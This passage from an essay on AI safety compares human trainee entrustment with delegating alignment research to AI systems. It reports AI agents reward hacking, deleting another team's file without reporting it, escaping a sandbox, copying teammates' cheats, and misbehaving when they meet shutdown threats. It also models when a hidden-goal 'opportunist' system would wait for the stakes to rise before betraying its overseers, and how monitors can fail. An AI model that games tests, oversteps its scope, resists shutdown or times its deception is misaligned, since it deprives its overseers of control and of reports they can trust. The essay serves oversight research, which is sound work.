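or about 50 times as high. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such an assumption, because they have the same weights and training.

Earlier proposals partly answer this worry. Responding to a similar worry about AI systems' judgment, Redwood Research points out that human researchers have the same problem, so it counts against AI only if AI is worse. This is fair, but the differences that Bowkis and colleagues list are good reasons to think AI could be worse. Carlsmith would reply that people can evaluate ordinary experiments. But even a routine safety test involves judgments about which behaviors to look for and how to interpret them.

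Sampling the logs, as Clymer proposes, would catch many careless or dishonest steps. It would not reliably expose a mistaken assumption underlying the whole project, since each step might look sound. Having an AI system choose the most important studies for people to read would make review easier, but the laboratory would then depend on the system's choice.

Bowkis and colleagues show how this failure could happen, but not how likely it is. To help with this, they suggest an experiment in which one team uses an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. They also suggest having an AI system replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. Reviewers could check the new studies more thoroughly, and these studies would have fewer hidden connections to one another.

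### How OpenAI decides to promote a model

AI laboratories already make decisions that resemble summative entrustment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and public release. According to EconoTimes, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

During research, the model runs on isolated computers without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of models try to break out of them. Before employees can use the model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. The model can then work with the internet and company systems. Employees' use serves as a period of supervised practice, and OpenAI examines the alerts from it and runs more tests before public release.

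For alignment research, the decision to let employees use a model may matter more than the decision to release it publicly. Employee use gives the model access to the company's internal systems, so an error at that stage could affect later models even if no customer ever used this one.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI describes safety cases as a long-term aim and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

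Several senior managers would review each document, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if staff failed to acknowledge a serious alert in time. The veto gives reviewers more power than a clinical competency committee, which only advises the program director. But these reviewers all work for a company that loses money when it delays a model.

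OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* gave the company's leaders more discretion. An internal group recommended safeguards, which the leaders could accept or reject, and a board committee oversaw their decisions. By August 2026, OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

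OpenAI sometimes declines to promote a model to wider use. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company had called the model state-of-the-art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science. But *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope and at reporting its own actions.

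In ten Cate and Chen's terms, the model fell short on integrity and humility, not capability. Residency programs find it hard to hold back a skilled trainee for lacking these qualities. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that it will act on a bad result even when doing so has drawbacks for the company. It is weaker evidence on whether the tests would catch a model that hid its faults.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, in which testers look for failures that the fixed tests miss. It also discusses whether test results hold in real use and whether models detect when they are being tested.

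In November 2026, OpenAI invited outside assessors to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors who see only what the company chooses to show them could miss problems it has overlooked.

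OpenAI has also proposed a staged plan, summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far their systems can exceed human abilities, raise these limits as confidence in safety improved, and show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate. The plan does not specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass it. Because it covers only how capable a system may become, a laboratory would still have to decide which research the system may do alone.

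Reviews also need enough time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period before a laboratory can use a new model internally for anything except safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The laboratory would file a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor, who could allow earlier use in an emergency. The waiting period would stop a laboratory from cutting tests short to meet a deadline, but it would not improve the tests themselves.

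### An alignment task written as an EPA

Under the EPA template, a laboratory would have to state exactly what it is permitting. Suppose it wants an AI system to design evaluations of whether other models report their own actions honestly, a weakness of GPT-6.1 Astra. The laboratory might fill in the eight parts like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Designing an evaluation of whether a model reports its own actions honestly |
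| Specification and limitations | Writing the tasks, building the test environment, running it on existing models and reporting the results; not evaluating itself, its copies or its successor, and not deciding whether to release a model |
| Risks in case of failure | A dishonest model passes, the tested model recognizes the test, or test questions leak into training data |
| Competency domains | Experimental design, programming, honest reporting |
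| Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | 30 supervised evaluations with no planted fault missed and few false alarms; reports failed runs; asks when instructions are unclear |
| Information sources | Results on models that researchers have trained to misreport, complete logs, and separate written reviews by two researchers |
| Expected level and stage | Level 2 for the first 30 evaluations; then level 3 on isolated computers, with a researcher on call and human review of a random fifth |
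| Expiry | Six months, or at once if the system's weights change |

People would also review every evaluation that might affect a release. The system would therefore have real independence only in exploratory work, where a bad evaluation mostly wastes time.

The evidence is fairly strong because researchers know the right answers. They can train a model to misreport its actions, mix it with honest models, and see whether the AI system's evaluation finds it. If its evaluations would miss one such model in ten, the chance of catching 30 different ones in a row is

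0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.04.

A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that the system misses fewer than one planted fault in ten. Faults that arise by accident may look different, so the laboratory should also include models like GPT-6.1 Astra, whose dishonesty nobody planned.

Judging a safety case is much harder to fit into the template. A laboratory could easily describe the task, its limits and the disaster an error might cause, but it would struggle to fill in the information sources. There are no past safety cases for very powerful AI with known right answers. Agreement with human experts would show only that the system judges as they do, and the system and the experts may share a mistake. Approving ten models without a disaster would prove little, because disasters might be rare even among badly judged models.

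According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), developers making such a case should be able to claim that training did not reward the model for subverting their controls, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted subversion during internal use, and that they would detect subversive reasoning. Developers can say that a model never attempted subversion only if their monitors would have caught an attempt, so one flaw in the monitoring could undermine several parts of the case.

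Researchers could plant errors in safety cases and see whether the AI system finds them. This test would be worth doing, but it would cover only errors that people had thought of. For now, an AI system could usefully look for gaps in a safety case while people judged the whole case themselves, though this would not be entrustment by ten Cate and Taylor's standard.

Under full deference, AI systems would build their own successors, so they would have to decide whether those successors are safe. If a laboratory moved to full deference because its people had become too slow, it would be handing over one of its most dangerous decisions with very little evidence that the systems could make it well.

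## What a clean record shows when goals may differ

Under the EPA template, a laboratory might give an AI system more freedom after the system had designed 30 evaluations without missing a planted fault. Flight instructors and surgeons also rely on a run of supervised work in which nothing went wrong. Such a run can establish that a trainee is competent, but it is much weaker evidence of what the trainee would do when nobody is watching, even if more supervised cases are added.

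### The 3/n rule

The formula for spot checks on a changed AI model also applies to trainees. If a trainee fails a share *p* of independent cases, the chance of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or roughly e<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. It falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate behind a clean record is therefore below about

3/*n*.

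Three hundred clean cases put the limit near 1 percent, and a single failure among them would raise it to about 1.6 percent.

A 1 percent limit on the failure rate is loose for an AI system, because if its copies do a million tasks, as many as 10,000 could go wrong. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, a laboratory would need 30,000 clean cases, and people would have to check each one well enough to notice a failure.

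The rule works only if the supervised cases are a fair sample of the later ones. Three hundred clean hernia repairs put no upper bound on a resident's failure rate in thyroid surgery, and running one test 300 times doesn't produce 300 independent cases. Supervision can also make the sample unfair, because someone was watching in every recorded case and many later cases will be unsupervised.

### Sound, careless and opportunist trainees

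Suppose 80 percent of a program's trainees are sound and never make a serious mistake. Another 10 percent are careless and make a serious mistake in 5 percent of cases. The remaining 10 percent are opportunists, who behave perfectly when watched and do as they like otherwise.

Sound trainees and opportunists always complete *n* supervised cases without a fault, while a careless trainee does so with probability 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. The table shows the probability that a trainee with a clean record belongs to each group.

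| Clean supervised cases | Sound | Careless | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 3.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 88.1% | 0.8% | 11.0% |
| 100 | 88.8% | 0.07% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 88.9% | Practically 0 | 11.1% |

Supervision works very well against carelessness. After 100 clean cases, the trainee is about 150 times less likely to be careless. But the chance that the trainee is an opportunist rises slightly, because the clean record rules out most careless trainees and no opportunists. That chance would still be 11 percent after a million clean cases. Repeated checks kept exposing the Atlas first officer because he couldn't control his panic. Jan Hendrik Schön, however, had a brilliant record for as long as other physicists saw only his finished graphs.

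The chance that a system is an opportunist falls only when the system passes a test that opportunists sometimes fail. Suppose a laboratory sets traps, which are chances to cheat that look unsupervised, and an opportunist has a 20 percent chance of falling for each one. If the system completes 100 ordinary cases and then avoids 12 traps, the chance that it is an opportunist falls below 1 percent. No number of ordinary cases could achieve this. The calculation assumes the traps are independent, but models can act differently when they recognize a test, and one that had learned to spot a single trap might spot all 12.

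### Waiting until betrayal pays

An opportunist also has to choose when to stop behaving well. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyzes how someone should decide whether to trust an adviser who may be a friend with the same goals or an enemy with opposite ones. Both will claim to be friends, so only their actions are informative. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy has reason to do this too, because a lie does more damage once people believe him. He is therefore helpful while the stakes are low, and lies when a decision is important enough to be worth losing his reputation.

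The same incentive can also make long-term arrangements work without binding contracts, since even a selfish partner will behave well while the relationship is worth more to him than a single betrayal.

A simple version of the enemy's choice shows what matters. Suppose that a betrayal gains him an amount equal to the current stakes and ends the relationship, and that the stakes grow by a factor *g* at each stage. If a gain one stage later is worth only a fraction *δ* as much to him as the same gain now, he does better to wait when

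*δ* × *g* > 1.

In the economist Joel Watson's 1999 models of "starting small", a person who is unsure of a partner begins with a minor project and raises the stakes gradually. If the partner is bad and impatient, he betrays her early, when he can do little harm.

A slow increase in stakes exposes more bad partners than a fast one. Suppose the stakes rise by 10 percent per stage. A partner who values the next stage at 85 percent of the present one betrays at once, because 0.85 × 1.1 is less than 1, while one who values it at 95 percent waits. If the stakes doubled at each stage, both would wait. But no rising schedule, however slow, exposes a partner who doesn't mind waiting.

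Medical training screens people partly in this way. Someone who wanted to exploit patients would first have to spend years as a closely watched trainee, and might look for a quicker opportunity elsewhere. An AI system may lose nothing by waiting, unless it expects the laboratory to replace it. If there is a 30 percent chance of replacement before each new stage, *δ* is at most 0.7, and a system with hidden aims does better by acting at once unless the stakes rise by more than 43 percent per stage. But if it expects its successor to share its aims, waiting can still serve those aims.

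Redwood Research's plan mostly assumes that the systems aren't scheming, and the stakes rise in one large jump when humans fully defer to them. A patient schemer would behave well in the smaller trials and wait for full deference.

### Delegating everything, or one kind of decision

A supervisor who can't rule out an opportunist may still gain by delegating some work. People hire financial advisers who charge more than they would like to pay, because the advisers know more than they do. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, examine when this reasoning holds. In their model, a person who is unsure of an agent's beliefs and values chooses whether to make a decision herself or leave it to the agent.

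Universal delegation means that she would be at least as well off leaving every possible decision to the agent. Even if they share the same values, an earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues shows that she must totally trust the agent's beliefs. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*, if she learned only that the agent expected *X* to be at least *t*, she would have to expect at least *t* herself:

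E[*X* | the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*.

Herrmann and colleagues prove what universal delegation requires when the agent's values may differ from those of the person delegating. For every pair of acts, if she would prefer the first to the second after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. The requirement is this strict because universal delegation covers every possible choice. If she and the agent disagreed about one pair, the agent might face exactly that choice and pick the act she considers worse.

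The theorem assumes a rich set of possible acts and an agent that consistently maximizes expected utility. Real AI systems are less consistent, but this inconsistency hardly makes it safer to trust them with everything.

Delegating a single class of decisions requires much less. In one of the paper's examples, the person will be able to buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. She thinks rain is 50 percent likely. The agent will estimate the chance at either 60 or 40 percent. She considers the agent far too cautious, because she believes that rain is certain when its estimate is 60 percent and that the day will be dry when its estimate is 40.

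At prices between 40 and 60 cents, the agent buys the bet only when rain is coming, which she couldn't do alone. At other prices, it makes the same choices she would make without its forecast. She should therefore delegate, even though they disagree. At 90 cents, for example, the agent would always refuse the bet, but she would want it if she knew its forecast was 60 percent.

Misalignment can also cancel out the benefit of an agent's extra knowledge. In another example, Alice can open a box containing −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, so opening it gains her 2 on average. Bob knows one value that the box doesn't contain. If he wanted the same thing as Alice, letting him choose would raise her average gain to 2.33. But opening the box is worth either 4 more to Bob than to Alice or 3 less, with equal probability. Letting him choose therefore gains her only 1.92 on average, less than the 2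 she gains by opening the box herself, so she should make the decision.

An agent's reach, the range of options available to it, also matters. In a third example, Bob judges boxes no better than Alice does, but he has access to two good boxes that she can't open. Her three boxes gain her 0.67 on average, and his five would gain her 1.90. She would profit from delegating to him even if he charged a fee of 1. An AI researcher might similarly be worth using because it can run experiments that people can't. But greater reach also gives a misaligned agent more ways to do damage.

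Combining this approach with the earlier figures gives a rough test for a laboratory. Suppose that delegating a kind of task gains *G* if the system is sound and costs *H* if it is an opportunist. After 100 clean cases, delegation is worthwhile when

0.888 × *G* > 0.111 × *H*,

or when the possible harm is less than about eight times the gain. Small experiments on isolated computers might meet this condition, but designing the next model almost certainly would not. More clean cases would leave the ratio at about eight, so the laboratory can do more by narrowing the scope, which reduces *H*.

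### How often current agents cheat

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI testing company Gray Swan, measures how often current AI agents engage in reward hacking, which means getting a passing result by exploiting how the work is graded. It covers 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage for software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

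The table shows rates for nine of the models, from Gray Swan's page and Faisal's article.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
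| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, which improves the estimate for that scenario but gives little information about new ones. By the 3/*n* rule, even a model that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios could cheat in up to about 12 percent of similar ones.

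Gray Swan funds its own public tests, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes it harder to train a model on the answers, but a model may still have learned to behave well on this general type of test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's good alignment scores come from better alignment or from training that taught its models to game the benchmarks.

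*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also reports cheating in every capability evaluation the institute ran. According to CyberScoop, the same research found that more capable models were no more likely to cheat. When a user challenged the models about breaking rules, fewer than half said it was wrong.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its permitted scope and took steps to hide what it did. The list can't show how common such conduct is, and it can't include agents that hid their actions successfully.

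### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also influence one another. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

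*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of influence, with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the test. A cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer, although its instructions forbade this.

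Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7 percent of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a file showing their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats that agents could see.

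| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

GPT-5.6 Luna cheated at a rate of 44 percent when it worked in a team with no cheat in view, much higher than its rate when working alone. This is probably because agents in the team were told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when they were told this, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't.

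Catching a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. When Vaid used an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat and its label also cheated. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

Vaid suggests that agents treat the acceptance of a teammate's code as permission, and that the code also gives them a method. The experiments support both explanations. Agents copied the same code more often when it was labeled "accepted", but many copied it even when it was labeled "rejected", perhaps because it was the only code they had seen pass.

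Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the system had already accepted it. A laboratory should therefore let agents raise objections before it accepts a piece of work, and accept code only after the code passes hidden tests.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on the next problem. In a smaller experiment, however, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those who had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only written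 notes, the difference nearly disappeared.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If these cases were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put its cheating rate on such problems below about 3.6 percent. But Gray Swan found that the same model cheated in 4.1 percent of runs on other tasks, so even a perfect record may not carry over to different work. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

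These agents weren't necessarily scheming, since they cheated in code that anyone could read. But the calculation with sound, careless and opportunist trainees treats a trainee's character as fixed, whereas agents with the same weights mostly obeyed the rule when working alone and mostly broke it after seeing one accepted violation. Their failures were also far from independent, so a laboratory can't use the 3/*n* rule to predict a team's conduct from tests of single agents.

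The rates in ordinary research teams could be much lower than in this study, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a test that honest work couldn't pass.

### Reasons to expect fewer opportunists

The 11 percent in the trainee example depends on assuming that one trainee in ten is an opportunist at the start. If the share were one in 100 and 89 percent were sound, the chance would level off at 1.1 percent, and delegation would be worthwhile for tasks whose possible harm was up to about 89 times the gain. People who agree completely about a system's record can therefore disagree about how far to trust it, and they need other evidence to settle the matter.

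Some of that evidence could come from inside the model. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. Its scale ran from 0 for a model working alone to 1 for a model told it could cheat. Models that saw a cheat labeled as accepted averaged 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label averaged 0.35. This fits the idea that models take acceptance as permission, but the margins of error overlap.

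A good detector of hidden aims would be valuable. Suppose it caught 80 percent of opportunists and wrongly flagged 5 percent of sound systems. If a system with 100 clean cases also passed this check, the chance that it was an opportunist would fall from 11.1 to about 2.6 percent. But it is hard to find out whether the detector catches 80 percent. Researchers can test it on models they have trained to deceive, but, as with planted faults, deception that arises by accident may look different.

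Current systems may not be capable enough to scheme well, which is another reason for optimism. To do so, a system has to work out when people are watching, hide its aims over many tasks, and avoid careless mistakes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found that agents' judgment and reliability were still weak. On tasks where they couldn't steadily improve by checking their score, they made critical errors and exaggerated what they had achieved.

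This argument is good for the systems METR studied, but models have improved quickly since then. It will also be weakest when a laboratory most needs it, because an AI system that can take over alignment research from top human experts will probably also be able to plan a deception.

Some researchers who have examined current models judge the risk to be low, as METR did for Anthropic's July 2026 models. These judgments deserve weight because outside evaluators have reason to find problems, but they often depend on what the developer discloses. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

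Cotra points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be even a few months ahead. Finding that today's models are low-risk can therefore justify using them now, but not giving a more capable model the same freedom.

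## The cases compared: which features transfer to AI researchers

A laboratory that can't find out what an AI system wants can still use safeguards that work whatever the system wants. Some safeguards in medical training are of this kind, such as leaving a resident off the operating schedule. Others, such as a telephone for calling a supervisor during the night shift, work only if the trainee uses them.

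The table sorts the main features of the human schemes by how much they depend on the trainee's goals. Revocation and sanctions have separate rows because revocation stops someone's work and sanctions deter misconduct. Asking for help has a row because every human scheme relies on people to do it between checks.

| Feature | Human example | With an AI researcher | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
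| Scoped permission | Solo endorsement for one model of airplane | Works whatever the system wants | Access controls the system can't change |
| Expiry | Reactor license that ends with the job | Works whatever the system wants | Access that lapses automatically |
| Shared failure records | Pilot Records Database | Works whatever the system wants | Records that others write and an outside body holds |
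| Revocation | Emergency order against a pilot | Works whatever the system wants | A way to do without the system |
| Graded supervision | The five supervision levels | Works if something replaces the human element | Monitors that pause the work, in place of the trainee's call |
| Observed competence | Supervised operations | Works if something replaces the human element | Tasks with known answers, in place of an expert's eye |
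| Recurrent checks | Yearly simulator tests | Works if something replaces the human element | Hidden checks and re-testing after changes, in place of tests for fading skill |
| Peer reporting | Doctors reporting colleagues | Works if something replaces the human element | Separate monitors, in place of professional duty |
| Sanctions | Probation or dismissal | Works if something replaces the human element | Penalties for the developer, in place of a career to lose |
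| Judged character | Months of watching a resident's conduct | Depends on shared goals | A reliable detector of hidden aims, which nobody has yet |
| Asking for help when unsure | Phoning the attending at night | Depends on shared goals | Compulsory pauses help, but only in situations people foresee |

### Limits that someone else enforces

Scoped permission, expiry, failure records and revocation work without the trainee's cooperation, because someone else enforces them. The Atlas first officer, for example, couldn't have kept a failure out of a database that his employers filled in.

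Failure records may suit AI systems better than they suit pilots. The FAA once resisted fuller training records because it wanted pilots to learn from mistakes without fear of punishment. An AI system doesn't need that protection. But a laboratory might keep training a model until its record looks clean, which could teach the model to avoid detection.

People can revoke an AI system's authority regardless of its goals only while they can manage without the system. After full deference, revocation would also depend on the system sharing their goals.

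### Replacing the human element

People already loosen their supervision of AI agents as they gain experience using them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. On the medical entrustment scale, they moved from proactive supervision (level 2) toward reactive supervision (level 3).

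Among Anthropic's wider customers, however, people supervised agents less on harder tasks. They were involved in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in long tasks, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks. A hospital would supervise complex cases more closely, and a laboratory should too. The laboratory also needs monitors that can pause the work, because at level 3 the supervisor otherwise steps in only when the trainee calls.

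Nobody can demonstrate a skill they lack, whatever their motives, but relying on observed competence requires an observer with the ability to recognize good work. Duijn, Welink and colleagues (2018), in *When to trust our learners?*, asked 17 medical and veterinary teachers what they would need to know before letting a learner work without direct supervision. The medical teachers gave the highest priority to whether the learner knows when a procedure is appropriate. The teacher's own observation of the learner, as often as necessary, ranked third. Both require a teacher with that ability. For hard-to-check tasks, a laboratory has to find similar tasks with known answers, such as experiments with planted faults.

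Even doctors do not reliably report one another, and AI agents may have their own reasons not to report their peers. According to Redwood Research, recent models appear to care about raising their peer agents' scores as well as their own. A laboratory should therefore use separate monitors to detect misconduct, and test them with planted cases. OpenAI did something similar when it let one employee of METR and one of Redwood stress-test its internal monitoring system for three weeks.

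### Asking for help when unsure

Between checks on their work, a resident phones the attending, a pilot speaks up to the other pilot, and a doctoral student takes a strange result to her adviser. Each of them needs the skill to notice that something is wrong and then has to choose to tell someone, which depends on what they want.

AI agents have been poor at noticing when they lack information they need. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Most of the gaps emerged only as the agent worked, and it could ask a simulated colleague about them. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four main models at finishing these tasks, solved 90.7 percent of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information. When it had to find the gaps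 and ask, it solved 39.3 percent. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1 to 9.4 percent.

Newer models have replaced all four, and a laboratory can train this skill. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking useful questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks. The improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

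Agents in HiL-Bench had to ask questions to succeed, so these results don't show whether an agent would ask when the answer might work against it. A scheming system could ask sensible questions about missing data but never mention a doubt that might lead people to restrict it.

Even trainees who share their supervisors' goals hold back from asking for help. *'It's a Cultural Expectation...'* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2009) describes medical trainees as reluctant to ask unless they believe it is absolutely necessary. For *Preserving Professional Credibility*, researchers observed teams at three Canadian teaching hospitals for 216 hours and interviewed many of their members. Trainees believed that asking too often would damage their credibility, so they saved up requests, prepared a plan first, and chose carefully whom to ask. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*,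 a review of research, adds that trainees worry about losing trust and autonomy, and that approachable supervisors make it easier to ask.

Supervisors may take this safeguard for granted. One teacher in the study by Duijn and colleagues wanted to know that a learner would "call when panic", but when the teachers ranked their priorities, the medical teachers gave this item no points and the veterinary teachers placed it seventh.

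A laboratory would create the same pressure if it counted questions against a system when deciding how much freedom to give it. But the laboratory can't reward every question either, because people have limited time to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents whose questions wait for the same person. Giving an agent more work that it can do without an answer can make it ask sooner, presumably because it can keep working while it waits, and this adds to the demand on that person.

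Automatic pauses could replace only part of what a trainee's call for help does. A laboratory could require approval for certain actions, or stop an experiment when two runs disagree. Suppose that a system runs into serious trouble in 200 of 10,000 tasks, and that automatic pauses catch 140 of these. People would miss 12 of the other 60 if the system reported 80 percent of them, and all 60 if it stayed silent. Pauses work only for the kinds of trouble that someone thought of in advance, while a resident can call because a patient seems wrong in a way she can't name. A scheming system could also look for trouble that the pauses don't cover. The laboratory would therefore still need the system to ask for help, which depends on the system sharing its goals.

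The safeguard would also weaken as AI systems took over more of the work. Redwood Research expects that the first systems to receive a handoff could still ask people for advice, but that asking them might eventually become too slow.

### Sanctions for something with no career

In the law review article *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe et al. (2025) point out that an official who abuses power risks prosecution and lawsuits, while an AI agent doing the same job doesn't. An agent that obeyed the law only when it was useful would mainly try to keep its user out of trouble, and would break the law when it expected to get away with it. They propose that developers build in a disposition to follow the law, and that anyone who wants to use an agent in certain high-stakes settings first show that it has one. This is a sensible aim, but a laboratory would have to establish that the disposition is real,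 which is again the problem of judging character.

Sanctions can transfer if they fall on the developer, because fines and liability can still influence the companies that build and use AI systems. O'Keefe et al. expect both to help in many settings. But sanctions also give the developer a reason to hide failures, so they need to come with a duty to report.

Threatening the system itself could make matters worse. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models office work in 35 scenarios and ran each scenario 25 times. While reading email or using other tools, a model might discover a threat, such as a planned shutdown or losing access to data. It might also discover an opportunity for misconduct, such as deceiving its employer or getting around a safety control. The table shows how often five of the models misbehaved.

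| Model | Opportunity only | Threat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.5% | 34.9% | 62.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.2% | 9.5% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.1% | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Adding a threat to an opportunity raised the rate of misconduct in seven of the ten models. The scenarios didn't present the threats as punishments, so they can't show whether a known penalty would deter a system. They do suggest that warning a system before suspending it is risky. A laboratory should cut off a system's access before the system can learn of the decision to suspend it, and keep suspension plans out of files the system can read.

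The results also support narrow scope. Removing the opportunity while leaving the threat in place lowered the rate of misconduct in nine of the ten models, and the exception, Claude Sonnet 4.6, hardly misbehaved. So a laboratory can probably achieve more by removing the means of misconduct than by threatening to punish it.

### Many copies of one model

Surgeons have different weaknesses, so one may notice what another has missed. A laboratory can't expect the same of copies of one AI model, because they share their flaws, although this also lets it test all the copies at once.

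Models from different companies are a better choice of reviewer, though less independent than they look. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size, and each pair's errors have correlation *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of

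*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.78, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 1.3. This overstates how many flaws the models share, because even ideal forecasters would be wrong together when something unlikely happened. Still, adding a second company's model doesn't double the protection.

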